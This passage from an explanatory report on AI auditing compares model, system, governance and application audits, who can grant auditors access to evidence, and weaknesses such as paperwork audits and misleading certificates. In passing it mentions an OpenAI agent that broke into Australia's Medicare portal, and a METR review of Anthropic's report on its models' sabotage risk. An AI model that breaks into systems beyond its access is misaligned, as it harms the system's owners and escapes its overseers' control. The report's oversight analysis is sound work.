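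| Result | Published ratios with no pass mark | An opinion: positive, positive with comments, or negative | The vendor's declaration that it complies |

The AI Act covers the vendors that Local Law 144 leaves out, but it lets vendors of hiring software check their own compliance. New York's law requires an independent auditor, who may know little about how the tool works.

### What each layer costs

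Auditors can also divide a wide frame into layers and examine each differently, as Mökander and colleagues do with their governance, model and application audits. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose a similar division for auditors who work inside AI companies and report to the board. Their *model-level* audits test what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. *System-level* audits examine the security and monitoring around the model, and *governance-level* audits examine who makes decisions and who can stop a release. Their division leaves out the products other companies build with the models, which Mökander and colleagues cover with application audits.

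| Audit level | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fast | High | High |
| System | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three together | Slowly | High | Medium |

Gomez and colleagues judged these ratings themselves and did not measure costs at real companies, but their reasons are plausible. Model tests need scarce specialists, and people keep finding new ways round a model's safeguards. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual model audit could miss two or three releases. They recommend annual reviews mainly for governance and stable security controls, and more frequent reviews for models after an incident or an unexpected jump in ability.

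A wider audit does not always cost more. In the table, governance is the cheapest level to audit even though it covers a whole company, because auditors rely mostly on interviews and documents. These give weaker evidence about the technology. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, but it left a known software flaw unrepaired and attackers exploited it. An audit becomes expensive when it is both wide and deep enough to compare the documents with what the systems do.

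Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, would put most of the effort into the application layer. Developers of large models disclose little about how they train or manage them, and few laws let outsiders check. Pinacho-Davidson therefore borrows the *zero-trust* principle from cybersecurity, which means trusting no component and verifying each one wherever possible. A company that rents a model from a developer can examine its own application, even if it can't inspect the developer.

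The proposed audit has two steps. In the first, automated tools converse with the model to find dangerous behaviour, and the auditor rates its *severity* by how much harm a response could do and how easily the model produces it. A harmful answer to an ordinary question is therefore more severe than one that takes an elaborate trick to produce. In the second step, the auditor estimates *risk* by combining severity with knowledge of the users, the industry and the organisation's rules. For example, a tendency to give wrong drug doses would be severe in any model, but it creates far more risk in a hospital's chatbot than in a tool for writing job advertisements.

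This is practical advice for companies that rent models, and it focuses on where people can get hurt. It is less convincing as a plan for society. Hundreds of companies might each pay to find the same fault in a shared model, and none of them could retrain it. Auditing applications would also have missed the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, because the company was running it internally. An audit of a customer's chatbot would be just as unlikely to reveal poor conditions for the Kenyan labellers.

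### Who can grant access

The layers also differ in who controls the evidence. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, assign different duties to the companies that provide general-purpose models and those that deploy them. Providers know whom they supply and can study how development choices affect fairness later. Deployers are closer to users and so can better test the system in its setting. Raman and colleagues ask both to collect and disclose information that others can use to judge particular cases. They set no required outcome, such as a minimum disparate impact ratio, because nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model.

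| What the auditor examines | Evidence | Who can grant access |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Outputs | Anyone with an account, if the terms of use allow testing |
| Model | Training data, source code and internal tests | The vendor |
| Application | Settings, logs, users and final decisions | The deployer, and sometimes the users |
| Organisation | Staff, contracts, incident records and minutes | Management, or a regulator with legal powers |
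| Law and purpose | Legal advice, briefings and budget papers | The government, or a court or public inquiry |

A law can require an audit from someone who lacks the evidence for it. Local Law 144 applies to employers, but Wright and colleagues note that neither employers nor their auditors typically have direct access to the vendor's training data or the inner workings of its tool. Barcelona Activa had the same difficulty with its recruitment platform. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, platforms must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions.

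Without such a duty, a company can limit what an audit covers by choosing what to release, as ShotSpotter tried to do when it offered code but no data. According to Geiger and colleagues, HireVue hired an independent firm, which found no bias, but HireVue did not let the firm examine its most controversial features, such as facial analysis.

Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since someone could steal a powerful model or misuse the details of its safeguards. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, limiting how long access lasts, or having them inspect the material in a secure room. They favour a permanent chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. The specialists add independence but may still have to take the company's word for important facts. When the evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's report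 on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers about detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence.

### Empty paperwork and false certificates

Critics of broad audits worry that they become paperwork, because it is easier to check that a company has a policy than that the policy works. Equifax is a good example. Critics of narrow audits worry that passing one will make a harmful system look respectable, which is roughly what some researchers said about pymetrics.

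New York's experience suggests that a narrow audit can have both faults. An audit of random scores is only paperwork, even though the calculation is exact. Gerchick and colleagues also found an auditor that declared tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data was missing for most applicants. They found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, which is far more than a table of impact ratios can support.

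A narrow audit can therefore still be a paperwork exercise. It helps more to require evidence from real use and to let someone other than the company check it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public repository run by the enforcement agency, a standard format that computers can read, and a rule against overwriting old audits. These changes would be fairly cheap and would make it much easier to notice that two employers had posted the same results.

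False certificates need a different remedy, because the calculation behind them may be correct. An auditor can state beside each verdict what it covers and what it leaves out, and avoid merging several verdicts into one. For the matching tool bought by UWV, the Dutch employment service, an auditor could give one pass or fail on whether older jobseekers get worse matches, and another on whether people can complain and get an answer within a set time. Whether the service should sort unemployed people by their distance from the labour market is a political question, so an auditor could report how many people the sorting affects and what happens to them, and leave the decision to parliament.
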